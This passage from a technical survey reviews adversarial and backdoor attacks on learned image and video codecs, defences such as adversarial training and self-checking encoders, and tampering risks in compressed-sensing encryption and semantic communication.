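The attacker can also leave the value unchanged and make the prediction less accurate. If the predicted mean moves from 0 to 3, encoding a 0 takes 21.7 bits. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises to 5, encoding a 0 takes 3.7 bits.

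This is possible because many codecs compute their predictions from the image. Hyperprior sends a second, much smaller latent as side information, which both the encoder and decoder use to compute the standard deviations. Later codecs also predict the means this way, and some add a context model, which uses values the decoder has already decoded. A change to the side information can worsen the predictions for many latent values at once.

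### Larger files

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MALICE*, attacked six codecs at six quality levels each, using the Kodak photographs. They followed the gradient of the estimated bit count and allowed a root-mean-square change of up to 7 grey levels out of 255. A change of that size gives a PSNR of about 31 dB between the original and the attacked image. They call the changes imperceptible, but their limit is 2.7 times the typical pixel change that Chen and Ma allowed.

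For the black-box attack, they trained five small networks that imitate JPEG at different quality settings, attacked those, and tried the resulting images on the real codecs. The table shows how many times larger the files became. Each range covers the six quality levels, and the black-box figures use whichever network worked best.

| Codec | White-box growth | Black-box growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016, fixed probabilities | 1.6 to 2.5 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
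| Hyperprior | 4.0 to 6.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Hyperprior with predicted means | 3.5 to 32.7 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| The same with a context model | 17.1 to 56.3 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Cheng2020 without attention | 6.0 to 30.1 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Cheng2020 with attention | 2.8 to 8.6 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

The 56-fold growth occurred at the lowest quality level, where clean files are smallest, so the ratio makes the absolute increase in file size seem larger than it is. Random noise of the same magnitude hardly changed the bit rate. JPEG was generally more robust to the black-box attack than the learned codecs were.

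At low quality levels, the decoded pictures stayed close to the originals. At the highest quality level, PSNR fell by 11 to 16% for most codecs, for example from 35 dB to about 30 dB, and by 43% for Cheng2020 without attention. The attack's objective had no term for preserving picture quality, so an attacker who added one could probably hide the damage better.

The codec with fixed probabilities resisted attack best. Liu and colleagues suggest that its estimate of the bit rate is less accurate and therefore misleads the attacker. A simpler explanation is that its probabilities don't depend on the image, so an attacker can change the latent values but not the probabilities used to encode them.

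Attention, a module that reweights a layer's features, also seemed to help, but it made almost no difference to the black-box results. So it may make the attacker's search harder without making the codec much more robust.

Liu and colleagues built a codec that combines fixed probabilities with attention. At the four lower quality levels, its files grew the least and it had the best ratio of PSNR to bit rate. That ratio is a poor measure of compression, because a codec can improve it by using fewer bits even if the picture gets worse.

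### Attacking size and quality together

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, let the attacker combine both goals by maximising

γᵣ · R + γ_d · D

where the attacker sets the weights for the bit rate R and the distortion D. They tried six combinations on eight codecs. In one version, the attacker knows the quality setting. In the other, a single image has to work at all six settings, and the search gives more weight to settings where the attack is doing badly.

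The table shows the average increase over all settings and combinations. Bit rates are in bits per pixel, and distortion is the mean squared error on the 0–255 scale.

| Codec | Bit rate, setting known | Distortion, setting known | Bit rate, setting unknown | Distortion, setting unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016 | 0.30 | 2,158 | 0.21 | 119 |
| Hyperprior | 1.66 | 522 | 0.47 | 79 |
| Minnen | 8.52 | 649 | 1.16 | 72 |
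| Cheng2020 | 1.53 | 434 | 0.50 | 96 |
| Song2021 | 1.84 | 1,796 | 0.72 | 194 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 7.64 | 311 | 5.25 | 137 |
| Zou2022 | 12.50 | 180 | 1.43 | 76 |
| Liu2023 | 3.94 | 1,427 | 0.46 | 140 |

Ballé 2016 again had the smallest growth in bit rate but the worst distortion, so fixed probabilities don't make a codec robust overall. Zou2022 had the opposite pattern. Song2021 and Liu2023 lost the most picture quality when the attacker pursued both goals at once, so testing each goal separately would have missed their worst case.

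Most attacks were considerably weaker when the attacker didn't know the quality setting, but HiFi-VRIC's bit rate still rose by 5.25 bits per pixel. HiFi-VRIC uses one set of basic weights for all its settings, so an image that inflates the file at one setting tends to do so at the others.

Wu and colleagues replaced parts of the attacked data with clean versions to find the source of the extra bits. An attack raised Minnen's bit rate to 13.7 bits per pixel. Restoring the clean latent values lowered it only to 13.5, but restoring the clean side information lowered it to 0.84. The attack therefore worked almost entirely by making the predictions worse. For Hyperprior, the altered latent values mattered about as much as the altered side information.

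Attacks raised Zou2022's bit rate to 20 bits per pixel, not far below the 24 of an uncompressed colour photograph. For HiFi-VRIC, the reported error in the predicted means averaged 48.7 million, but the bit rate was only 16.6 bits per pixel. Codecs normally set a minimum probability, which would explain why the bit rate stayed finite. Lu and colleagues regard such attacks as useful stress tests because they expose numerical instability that tests on clean images miss.

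For distortion, by contrast, the layer that enlarged the perturbation most was the decoder's inverse normalisation, which undoes the encoder's normalisation. HiFi-VRIC and Zou2022 lack this layer and had the smallest increases in distortion when the attacker knew the setting.

The strength of these attacks is hard to judge because the paper gives the budget as 0.001 in an averaged l2 norm, which could mean a mean square or a root mean square. The attacked image would have a PSNR of 30 dB relative to the original under the first reading and 60 dB under the second. The first seems more likely, since the method follows that of Chen and Ma.

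### Learned video compression

A video codec saves bits by predicting frames from other frames. It compresses the first frame of a group as a still image, and for the rest it mostly stores motion and the remaining differences. An error in one frame can therefore affect the frames predicted from it.

In *RoVISQ*, Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues (2022) attacked three learned video codecs (DVC, HLVC and FVC) with perturbations optimised over whole groups of 10 or 11 frames, changing each pixel value by up to 10/255. Their bandwidth attack multiplied the bit rate by up to 2.03, 2.12 and 2.37 on three sets of standard test videos, while picture quality (PSNR) fell by only 0.01 dB. Viewers would see the video stall or, if the service adapts to the available bandwidth, drop to a lower resolution. A separate attack on picture quality lowered PSNR by up to 5.4 dB at nearly the same bit rate.

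These figures come from attacks on recorded videos. For live video, Chang and colleagues computed a single perturbation in advance that works on any footage. They trained it with different frame structures, compression settings and random time shifts, so it doesn't have to be synchronized with the stream. The attacker could insert it through malware on the camera, or between the camera and the encoder if the connection is unencrypted.

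They tested this perturbation on codecs unknown to the attacker and compared it with Gaussian noise.

| Target | Bit rate, attack | Bit rate, noise | PSNR, attack | PSNR, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six unseen learned codecs | +29 to +33% | +15 to +18% | −0.9 to −1.0 dB | −1.4 to −1.7 dB |
| H.264 | +65% | +46% | −1.0 dB | −1.3 dB |
| H.265 | +78% | +62% | −1.6 dB | −1.7 dB |

Noise alone would have caused about half of the bit-rate growth in the learned codecs and most of it in the conventional codecs, H.264 and H.265. The noise was slightly stronger overall than the attack, because its standard deviation was at least as large as the most the attacker could change any single value. The conventional codecs' bit rates grew more than those of the learned codecs, so learned video compression isn't always more fragile.

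Later work on video includes *NetFlick* (2023), which attacks learned video codecs with flickering perturbations. *On the Robustness of Neural-Enhanced Video Streaming against Adversarial Attacks* studies services that send lower-quality video and sharpen it with a neural network on the viewer's device. It reports that an attacker between the server and the viewer can use the codec stage to severely degrade the sharpened video.

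### Two images with one bitstream

Any lossy codec discards detail, so different images can compress to the same bitstream. With JPEG, such images usually look alike. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li showed that images with different content can share a bitstream when compressed with a learned codec.

The attacker picks a target image t, starts from an unrelated source image, and changes it to minimise

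‖f(x) − f(t)‖

where f is the encoder before rounding. Once every latent value is close enough to the target's, rounding produces the same integers and therefore the same bitstream. The search stops at the first exact match.

Ordinary gradient descent either fails to get close enough to match the target's bitstream or turns the source into the target. The attacker can avoid this by updating only some of the pixels. The best setting changes every third row and leaves the rest untouched, which preserves much of the source. In a 256 × 256 colour image, the attacker can still adjust about 65,000 values. If these outnumber the latent values, there may be many ways to match the target.

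Madden and colleagues tested Hyperprior and two versions of a codec with fixed probabilities. The table gives the share of attempts that produced an exact collision.

| Codec | Quality level | Faces | ImageNet | Kodak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities, both versions | 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed probabilities, both versions | 4 | 32% | 94% | 92% |
| Hyperprior | 1 | 19% | 5% | 33% |
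| Hyperprior | 2 | 11% | 4% | 17% |

All attempts at higher quality levels failed. According to the paper, these codecs compress better than JPEG only below level 5, so the vulnerable settings include those people have reason to use. Attacks on JPEG also failed, but this is weaker evidence of JPEG's robustness than it seems, because JPEG's transform preserves distances, so matching its values before rounding means nearly reproducing the target image. A better test would look for images that match only after rounding.

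The changes to the source were large. For the codec with fixed probabilities, the average distance per pixel was 0.53 to 0.89 from the source and 0.71 to 1.15 from the target. Pixel values appear to be scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, so two unrelated images would be about 1.4 apart. The source remains recognisable under heavy noise, with an MS-SSIM of roughly 0.7, while similarity to the target is below 0.2.

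A collision is also an exact version of the replacement attack in *Control Your View*, because the decoder returns the same picture it would return for the target. However, the attacker has to alter the source much more visibly.

Madden and colleagues attribute collisions to encoders that map distant images to nearby latents. They define C as the largest ratio of the distance between two images to the distance between their latents. For an orthogonal transform of random images with independent pixels, they prove that two images with the same bitstream are at most √2 apart per pixel. For a learned encoder, the limit is √2 · C. But two unrelated images of this kind are typically √2 apart anyway, so even the limit for orthogonal transforms rules out very few collisions. Real photographs are safer from collisions under JPEG than this limit implies, because most of their energy lies in the large,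 low-frequency coefficients that JPEG keeps.

The proposed fix is to run part of the codec at half precision, which stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Madden and colleagues discovered it by accident when their attack failed until they turned off a faster, less precise mode on their graphics processor. At quality level 1, half precision reduced the attack's success rate from as high as 100% to zero for all three codecs.

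This probably blocks the search without removing the collisions. Different images can still share the same latents at lower precision, and the lower precision may merge some latents that were distinct. An attacker could search at full precision and then adjust individual pixels until the half-precision codec produces a match. The defence also requires everyone who checks a bitstream to reproduce the same low-precision arithmetic.

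The sensitivity to precision also raises a doubt about whether the attack would survive saving the images as ordinary files. Saving rounds pixels to whole grey levels, which could easily undo an exact match, and the published algorithm has no step that does this rounding. However, 90% to 97% of collisions found on one version of the fixed-probability codec also worked on the other, which would be surprising if the matches were so fragile, unless the two encoders are closely related. No collisions transferred to or from Hyperprior.

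Collisions matter when somebody uses a bitstream to identify the original image. Suppose a camera signs a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the compressed file as proof of what it recorded. A forger could later present a different original that compresses to the same bitstream, and the signature would be valid for it too. The owner could also disown the true original by claiming that the signed file came from another image. Digital identity documents and blockchain records have the same weakness if they hash the compressed file. The signature still identifies the decoded picture, because everyone who decodes that bitstream gets the same result. Hashing the original pixels would avoid the problem, but anyone checking the hash would then need the uncompressed image.

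### Encoders with a hidden trigger

The attackers described so far could only supply images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who also alters the encoder before the victim installs it. The decoder and the probability model stay the same, so recipients can keep their usual software. Yu and colleagues did not use the poisoned training data described in the first section, because a codec learns to reproduce its input, so it has no separate label to falsify.

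The attacker trains a small network to add the trigger. The network divides the image into patches, converts each patch into frequencies as JPEG does, adds a pattern that combines a general part with weights for that patch, and then converts the patches back into pixels. The typical change is at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels, which gives a PSNR of at least 46 dB.

To make files larger, the attacker trains the encoder and the trigger to minimise

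R(x) + λ · max(D(x), D(T(x))) − β · R(T(x))

where T(x) is the image with the trigger. The first term keeps clean files small, the second protects the quality of both pictures, and the third rewards a large file when the trigger is present. Other losses ruin the decoded picture at a similar bit rate, or mislead software that reads it.

Yu and colleagues planted four triggers in a single Cheng2020 encoder:

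| Input | PSNR | Bits per pixel | Effect on segmentation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, original encoder | 31.1 dB | 0.27 | – |
| Clean image, altered encoder | 30.9 dB | 0.26 | – |
| File-size trigger | 31.1 dB | 9.05 | – |
| Quality trigger | 5.0 dB | 0.22 | – |
| Car trigger | – | – | 78% of car pixels labelled as road |
| Vegetation trigger | – | – | 95% of vegetation pixels labelled as building |

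The file-size trigger made files about 35 times larger without visibly damaging the picture. The altered encoder performed almost like the original on clean images, so a routine check could miss it, as with the poisoned compressed-sensing systems. The attack on segmentation, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, also worked on a different network from the one used in training.

Yu and colleagues also tried a benign use, in which people add a trigger to hide their identity in photographs. The trigger cut face recognition accuracy from over 90% to an average of 28%.

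Blurring images before compression weakened the quality trigger in a Hyperprior encoder. The strongest blur tested raised the decoded PSNR of triggered images from 3.5 to 20.8 dB, but it also lowered the PSNR of clean images from 31.0 to 28.8 dB. When the attacker tripled the trigger's strength, PSNR fell to 4.1 dB despite the blur. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) adds a second training stage and a more careful choice of frequencies so that triggers survive such filters better.

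Once the altered encoder is in place, a backdoor is much easier to use than an ordinary adversarial attack. The trigger network runs once per image instead of taking many gradient steps. The change to the image can also be smaller; the budget was about a fifth of the one in *MALICE*. But the attacker has to get the altered encoder installed and still needs a way to add the trigger to images. With JPEG AI, manufacturers may supply their own encoders, so a buyer may have no official encoder weights to compare against.

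## How can a learned codec be defended?

Developers can retrain a codec on attacked images, or process each image before compression without changing the codec. Both approaches reduce the damage but don't eliminate it, and several of these defences make compression of unattacked images worse. The most promising defences rely on the fact that an encoder, unlike a classifier, can decode its own output and compare the result with its input.

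### Retraining on attacked images

Chen and Ma take a finished codec and train it further. In each of 1,000 rounds they pick eight image patches, run 300 steps of their own attack on them, and adjust the codec's weights to reduce

R(x′) + λ · D(x′, C(x′))

This is the usual training loss with the attacked image x′ in place of the clean one. The codec has to reproduce x′, including the perturbation, so it learns not to enlarge the perturbation but doesn't learn to remove it. Attacking one batch takes about 22 seconds on a single graphics card, and the attacks alone take about six hours per quality level.

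Retraining lowered the average amplification of four codecs from 12.7–17.3 dB to 8.9–11.5 dB. The retrained codecs still made the typical pixel change about three to four times as large. The retrained Hyperprior codec also preserved image quality much better when Chen and Ma compressed the same photographs 50 times, although it had not been trained on repeated compression.

Adversarial training can make a codec compress clean photographs worse, depending on how strong the training attacks are. With perturbations at 40 dB, the codec compressed clean photographs about as well as before. Training with stronger perturbations, at 30 dB, made it more robust but clearly worse at compressing clean photographs, especially at high bit rates.

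Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression*, also trained at about 30 dB and measured this loss. They retrained one codec against attacks on picture quality and another against attacks on file size, alternating between clean and attacked images. The cost in the table is R + λD, so lower is better.

| | Cheng2020 without attention, quality attack | Minnen, file-size attack |
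|---|---|---|
| Effect of attack before retraining | PSNR falls by 62% | File grows 19.2-fold |
| Effect of attack after retraining | PSNR falls by 12% | File grows 1.4-fold |
| Cost on attacked images | 74.1 → 3.3 | 3.8 → 0.56 |
| Cost on clean images | 1.10 → 1.69 | 0.43 → 0.58 |

Retraining raised the cost on clean images by 54% in the first case and 34% in the second. On these figures, it lowers the average cost only if attackers have altered more than about one image in 120 in the first case, or one in 23 in the second. Few photo services are likely to face that many attacks, though a service that can't tolerate a single ruined picture might still choose to retrain.

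Training also has to cover the kinds of attack the codec will face. Wu and colleagues compared training on one kind of attack with training on random mixtures of distortion and bit-rate attacks. Without a defence, HiFi-VRIC's bit rate rose by an average of 7.6 bits per pixel under their attacks. The increase was still 6.9 after training on distortion attacks alone, but only 0.4 after training on mixtures.

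Liang, Pun and Lin argue that adversarial training may only move the weak spots, so an attacker could find new ones in the retrained codec. Zhu's and Wu's teams both ran new attacks on their retrained codecs and did much less damage than before, which suggests that retraining does more than move the weak spots. But both teams used the same type of attack in training and testing, so a different type might do more damage.

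Some later work changes the training itself. Liang, Pun and Lin cite a 2024 method by Cao and colleagues that adds knowledge distillation, in which a trained model guides the training of another.

Adversarially trained codecs are difficult to test independently because few people have access to them. In March 2026, Bychkov and colleagues wrote that they had found no public weights for such a codec, so their benchmark doesn't include one. Chen and Ma say that all their materials are public, which should at least let others repeat the training.

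### Transforming the image and undoing it

A defender can weaken a perturbation by mirroring the image before compression, because the perturbation relies on the exact pattern of weights in the encoder's filters. Suppose one filter multiplies four neighbouring pixels by 2, 1, −1 and 2 and adds the results. An attacker who raises the first, second and fourth pixels by one grey level and lowers the third by one changes the sum by 6. Mirroring reverses the order of these changes, so they alter the sum by only 2. The codec handles a mirrored photograph about as well as the original, and the receiver mirrors the decoded picture back.

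This fails if the attacker knows about the flip. Write T for the flip, so that the defended codec returns T(C(T(x))). A flip only rearranges pixels, so Tδ is exactly as large as δ, and

‖T(C(T(x + δ))) − T(C(T(x)))‖ = ‖C(Tx + Tδ) − C(Tx)‖

The attacker therefore faces the same problem as before, on a flipped photograph. Unless flipped photographs are harder to attack, the defence gains nothing.

Chen and Ma use a stronger version, called geometric self-ensemble. The encoder makes eight copies of the image from four rotations, each with and without mirroring. It compresses and decodes all eight, reverses the transforms and keeps the result closest to the input. It stores a three-bit index of the chosen copy so that the decoder can undo the right transform. An attack succeeds only if a single perturbation makes all eight copies fail.

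The table gives the average amplification in PSNR, with perturbations at 40 dB.

| Codec | No defence | Best of eight | Retraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016 | 17.3 dB | 12.7 dB | 11.5 dB | 9.0 dB |
| Hyperprior | 13.8 dB | 8.6 dB | 9.8 dB | 8.3 dB |
| Minnen | 12.7 dB | 10.9 dB | 8.9 dB | 8.6 dB |
| Cheng2020 | 16.1 dB | 10.8 dB | 10.6 dB | 9.1 dB |

Choosing the best of eight versions of an image worked almost as well as retraining for Cheng2020 and better than retraining for Hyperprior. It can't increase the distortion of a clean image, because the untransformed version is always one of the candidates, but it requires eight times as much compression work and helped little against repeated compression. Chen and Ma describe no attack that targets all eight versions together, so the method is probably less effective than their figures indicate.

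Song, Choi and Han proposed a related defence in 2024 that needs no retraining. According to Bychkov and colleagues, it combines random image transformations with a two-way compression strategy. Liang, Pun and Lin describe the encoder as trying several transforms, each paired with its inverse, and again keeping the reconstruction with the smallest error. They argue that this works against an attacker who doesn't know the transforms, but that one who does can include all of them in the attack. Randomness makes this harder because the attacker can't predict which transforms the encoder will try, but the attacker could try averaging the gradient over many random draws.

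### Cleaning the image with another network

A separate network can purify the image before the codec compresses it, and its changes don't need to be undone afterwards. Bychkov and colleagues tested three such networks alongside six reversible defences. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, DISCO rebuilds each pixel from features of its surroundings, and MPRNet is a multi-stage image restoration network. The reversible defences were flips, random rotations, random rolls (which shift the image and wrap it around the edge), random reordering of the colour channels, a random mixture of rotations, rolls and channel reordering, and the best-of-eight method.

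Measured by amplification in VMAF, DISCO did best on average, while DiffPure gave the most consistent results. Flips also worked well, but rotations and rolls did worse. Rotating by an arbitrary angle requires interpolating pixels, which blurs the picture, and a roll creates an artificial edge where opposite sides meet. A roll may also leave the perturbation mostly effective, because a convolutional codec applies the same filters everywhere and the perturbation moves with the picture.

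The success of flips is puzzling. Bychkov and colleagues define their attacks as adaptive, but attribute this success to perturbations not transferring to the flipped image. The equation above implies that an attacker who accounts for a fixed flip doesn't need the perturbation to transfer. Either the attacks did not fully adapt to the flip, or the codecs are harder to attack on flipped photographs for an unknown reason.

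The ranking also changes with the measure. In an appendix that plots SSIM against bit rate for two codecs, Bychkov and colleagues name rotation, best-of-eight and DiffPure as the most effective defences. Only DiffPure does well in both rankings. It is also the slowest, taking about 307 milliseconds for a Kodak photograph, compared with 173 for DISCO and less than one for a flip.

In many cases, the undefended codec offered a better balance of quality and bit rate than the defended one, even on attacked images. Purification suits classifiers, which only have to output the right label, but a codec's user wants the original detail. Suppose a codec reproduces a clean photograph at 36 dB and a purifier changes that photograph by the equivalent of 32 dB. If the two errors are independent, their mean squared errors add, and the final picture is at only 30.5 dB. Any false detail the purifier adds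 also takes extra bits to encode.

Simple filters have the same drawback. Chen and Ma tried shrinking and re-enlarging images, and reducing the number of grey levels. Both lowered the amplification, but the total loss of quality was similar to or worse than with no defence. With only 16 grey levels, rounding the image before compression already causes a typical error of about 5 levels out of 255, which is a PSNR of about 34 dB.

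The scoring may partly explain the poor results on attacked images. The benchmark compares the decoded image with the attacked input, so it penalises a purifier for removing the attacker's change, as the fidelity loss does.

### Checking the decoded picture before sending it

An encoder has the original image, so it can decode its own bitstream and measure both the error and the file size. A classifier under attack can't check its output this way because it doesn't have the correct label. The encoder's check immediately reveals severe distortion or a greatly inflated file, whether an attacker or an unusual photograph caused it. It would also expose a collision, because the bitstream would decode to the attacker's target image, which looks nothing like the input. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* proposes lower-precision arithmetic as a defense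 against collisions.

When the check fails, the encoder could switch to a conventional codec. Zhu and colleagues suggest conventional codecs as a defence where larger files are acceptable. They tested H.266 on images altered to attack Cheng2020. PSNR fell from 35.1 to 8.5 dB with Cheng2020 but only from 46.0 to 43.6 dB with H.266. The H.266 bit rate rose from 0.66 to 2.4 bits per pixel. An attack designed for H.266 might do more harm.

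The encoder can also try to counter an attack by repeatedly adjusting the input image to lower R + λD, without changing the decoder. Wu and colleagues call this online updating. To test how well it protects the side information, they restored the clean latent values and measured the remaining bit rate. For Minnen, this was 13.5 bits per pixel without a defence, 2.7 after adversarial training and 0.5 after online updating. For Song2021, online updating lowered it only from 3.16 to 3.14, while adversarial training lowered it to 0.92. The attacker in these tests did not account for online updating.

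Liang, Pun and Lin reduced the repair to a single step and tested it against attackers who knew about it:

1. The encoder adds random noise of up to 0.04 per pixel value, about 10 grey levels.
2. It compresses and decodes the result, then computes a loss from the bit rate and the difference from the image it received.
3. It moves every pixel value by 0.04 in the direction that lowers this loss, without exceeding a total change of 0.04.
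4. It compresses the adjusted image, or the received one if that has the lower loss.

They found that an attack can need hundreds of steps, while one or two large steps undo most of it. They suggest that harmful images lie in a thin, curved, tube-like region. The attacker has to follow the curve in small steps, but the defender can step out sideways. This is a hypothesis based on how the searches behave, and nobody has mapped such a region in full.

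The comparison in the last step guarantees that the loss on any input is no higher than it would be without the defence, so the worst-case loss can't increase either. It doesn't guarantee any particular improvement. Liang, Pun and Lin switched the comparison off in their experiments to show the effect of the adjustment alone.

The table shows averages over the tested codecs. Attackers computed gradients either by treating the defence as the identity function or by differentiating through it exactly.

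| Attack | Measure | No defence | Defence, approximate gradients | Defence, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on quality, 16/255 | PSNR | 9.9 dB | 24.6 dB | 25.0 dB |
| PGD on file size, 16/255 | Bits per pixel | 18.0 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Joint attack, l2 | PSNR | 7.6 dB | 26.7 dB | – |
| Joint attack, l2 | Bits per pixel | 15.2 | 7.6 | – |
| PGD on a classifier, 8/255 | Accuracy | 0.4% | 28.1% | – |

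Quality recovers far better than file size. Bit rates also differ widely between codecs, which the average doesn't show. With approximate gradients, DCAE's bit rate fell from 14.3 to 1.1 bits per pixel, so the other four codecs must still have averaged about 14.5.

The PGD attacks on quality and file size may have been weaker than they look. Each of the 400 steps changed a pixel by at most 1/400 of the allowed perturbation, so a pixel could reach the limit only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. The defence's random noise could easily make the signs fluctuate and keep the perturbation small. The joint attack used an optimiser without this restriction, and the defence still restored much of the quality, but that attack used only approximate gradients.

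Liang, Pun and Lin also tested the picture-replacement attack from *Control Your View*, but only with an attacker who did not account for the defence. The defence raised PSNR on three codecs from 12.6–15.7 dB to 21.7–24.4 dB. Adding random noise alone gave 16.5–21.5 dB, so a good part of the recovery came from disturbing a fragile perturbation.

All these checks compare the decoded picture with the file the encoder received. If someone altered that file beforehand, a decoded picture that faithfully reproduces the perturbation passes. An image that already fools a classifier without compression would therefore pass too. To detect the change, the encoder would need evidence from before the attack, such as a camera's signature on the original pixels.

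## Can someone who intercepts a compressed signal change its meaning?

Someone who intercepts a compressed signal can change its meaning if the receiver can't check where the data came from. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this. Secrecy means that an eavesdropper can't read a message, while integrity means that the receiver can detect a change to it, and a system can have one without the other. Compressed sensing with a secret matrix offers some secrecy but almost no integrity, and a learned codec with public weights offers neither.

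### The measurement matrix as a key

A measurement matrix A known only to the sender and receiver can serve as an encryption key. The signal x is the message, the measurements y = Ax are the encrypted version, and sparse recovery decrypts them. This suits small battery-powered sensors, which have to compute Ax anyway.

Rachlin and Baron published the first security analysis of this idea in 2008. They showed that it lacks perfect secrecy, meaning that the measurements reveal something about the signal, at least to an attacker with unlimited computing power. For example, an all-zero signal always gives all-zero measurements. They also argued that an attacker with realistic computing power can't recover the signal, as long as the sender uses each matrix only once. *Low-complexity Multiclass Encryption by Compressed Sensing* (2013) traces the leaks to linearity, which means that doubling the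 signal doubles the measurements and similar signals have similar measurements.

Bianchi, Bioglio and Magli (2016), in *Analysis of One-Time Random Projections for Privacy Preserving Compressed Sensing*, worked out what an eavesdropper can learn about a signal from its measurements when the entries of A are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance v, and every signal gets a new matrix. Each measurement is a weighted sum of these entries, so it is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance v‖x‖². Its distribution therefore depends only on the signal's energy, ‖x‖². The signals (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an energy of 25, so an eavesdropper can't tell them apart. The eavesdropper can estimate the energy fairly easily, with a typical error of about 14% from 100 measurements.

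The sender can close this leak too by dividing y by its length and sending the energy over a separate secure channel. The normalised measurements then have perfect secrecy. Perfect secrecy is hard to achieve in practice because it requires a truly random matrix for every signal, and the matrix is far larger than the signal. A real sensor would generate its matrices from a short key with a pseudo-random number generator, so the secrecy would depend on that generator.

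Other matrices reveal more about the signal. If every entry of A is +1 or −1, the signal (5, 0) always gives 5 or −5, while (3, 4) gives ±1 or ±7, so a single measurement distinguishes them. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that compressed sensing generally does not meet cryptographic standards but can be useful for obscuring data.

### What known signals reveal

An eavesdropper may learn some of the signals from another source, for instance because the camera filmed a public event. Cambareri, Mangia and colleagues (2015), in *On Known-Plaintext Attacks to a Compressed Sensing-Based Encryption*, calculated how much one known signal reveals about a matrix of +1s and −1s that the sender never reuses. For each row of A, the eavesdropper has to find signs that make the signed sum of the signal's values equal to the measurement. If the signal is (1, 2, 3) and the measurement is 0, both (+, +, −)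 and (−, −, +) fit. For n whole numbers of size up to L, the expected number of fitting rows is about

(2ⁿ / L) · √(3 / (πn))

For a greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels with L = 128, this gives 1.25 × 10¹²²⁹ rows, out of about 10¹²³³ possible rows. Knowing the image rules out all but about one row in 8,400, which provides 13 bits of information about a 4,096-bit row. Cambareri's team also tried to decode other images and heart traces using matrices that fitted a known pair, but this was of no real help.

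This calculation treats the signs as independent, but a real sensor derives them all from one key. If the key is 128 bits long, about ten 13-bit measurements contain enough information to determine it. After that, only the difficulty of searching for the key protects the sender.

A weak generator removes that difficulty. Cambareri and colleagues warn against shift registers, simple circuits whose output an attacker can predict after seeing twice as many bits as the key has. A known image may be enough to break such a system, even though it doesn't reveal individual signs. Flipping the sign of a pixel value p changes the measurement by 2p, so an attacker can tell from the remainder after dividing the measurement by 4 whether the number of minus signs on odd-valued pixels is even or odd. With a shift register, this gives a linear equation in the key bits (modulo 2), and 128 independent equations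 determine a 128-bit key.

Reusing a matrix is more dangerous still. An attacker who knows n linearly independent signals and their measurements can write the signals as the columns of a square matrix X and the measurements as the columns of Y. Then Y = AX, so

A = YX⁻¹

For the 64 × 64 image, this takes 4,096 known images. If all the signals a sensor records lie in a space of only d dimensions, d known signals are enough to decode the rest. Bianchi and colleagues add that an attacker may identify a reused matrix with blind source separation, which separates mixed signals without requiring any known ones.

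### Changing a message without the key

An attacker who can't read the measurements can still alter them. Multiplying them by a number c gives

cy = cAx = A(cx)

An attacker who multiplies every measurement by c produces the correct measurements of the signal cx, without needing to know A or x. Without noise, l1 minimisation then returns c times the original answer, because scaling every candidate doesn't change which one has the smallest sum of absolute values. An attacker could shrink the heartbeats in a medical trace or, with c = −1, turn them upside down. A decoder that allows for a fixed amount of noise gives nearly the same result. In the three-number example with ε = 0.1, doubling the measurements changes the answer from (0, 0, 1.93) to (0, 0, 3.93).

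Even the scheme with perfect secrecy has this weakness. Normalising fixes the length of the measurements, so most values of c no longer work, but −y has the same length as y, so an attacker can still flip the signal's sign without learning anything about the signal.

If the sender reuses the matrix, the attacker can also combine messages:

y₁ + y₂ = A(x₁ + x₂)

Adding an old message to a new one adds the signals they encode. Suppose the attacker knows that one old recording shows an empty room and another shows the same room with a person in it. The attacker can subtract the first recording's measurements from the second's and add the result to the measurements of a new recording, which inserts the person into it.

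Sparse recovery may fail after such a change, because the sum of two k-sparse signals can have 2k non-zero coefficients. In the three-number example, (2, 0, 0) gives the measurements (2, 0), and (0, 2, 0) gives (0, 2). These measurements add to (2, 2), which decodes to (0, 0, 2) instead of the signals' sum, (2, 2, 0). Using a new matrix for every signal prevents these additions, because an old message then acts like noise, but it doesn't prevent scaling.

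Sharing part of the key also lets some receivers tamper with messages. Cambareri and colleagues study systems with two classes of receivers, in which the lower class gets a version of A with a few wrong signs and so recovers only a rough signal. With 3% of the signs wrong, lower-class receivers who know the original image still face about 6 × 10²³⁴ candidates for each row of the true matrix, so they can't easily find it. But they can add some detail d to a message for the upper class by adding their own approximate measurements of d. Each wrong sign changes a weight by 2, so the error in these measurements is about 2√0.03, or 35% of their length. The upper-class receiver would see the detail with some noise.

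### Replacing a latent in transit

With a public learned codec, the attacker knows the decoder and can choose the new content much more precisely. In December 2025, Xi and Zhu described two such attacks on semantic communication systems, which transmit latents wirelessly. The diffusion attack adds noise to the intercepted latent and then removes it with a diffusion model, guided by a text description of the picture the attacker wants. The gradient attack, which doesn't require a generator, decodes the latent, uses CLIP to score how well the picture matches the description, and adjusts the latent to raise the score. Random changes to a latent only blur or distort the picture.

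In both attacks, the attacker needs access to read and rewrite the whole latent, and the link delivers all bits without error. Xi and Zhu tested 256 × 256 pixel images on four image tokenizers, which are codecs whose latents consist of entries from a fixed codebook.

Their evidence consists of example pictures, covering six descriptions for the diffusion attack and two for the gradient attack. They report no success rates. They say the altered latents keep natural statistics and are therefore hard to detect, but they show no such statistics and test no detector. They also planned to cover receivers that output a label instead of a picture, but give no results for these.

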